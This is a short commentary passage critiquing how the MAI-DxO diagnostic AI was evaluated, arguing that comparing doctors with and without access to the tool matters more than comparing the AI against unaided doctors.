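The full title of the article by Carvalho and colleagues calls "AI vs doctors" the wrong question, and adding another group of unaided doctors would not answer that objection. If MAI-DxO is meant to complement doctors, as Microsoft told Fortune, the most relevant comparison is between doctors who can consult it and doctors who can't. The preprint did not include a group of doctors working with MAI-DxO, and none of the published scores from the *Science* study comes from such a group.
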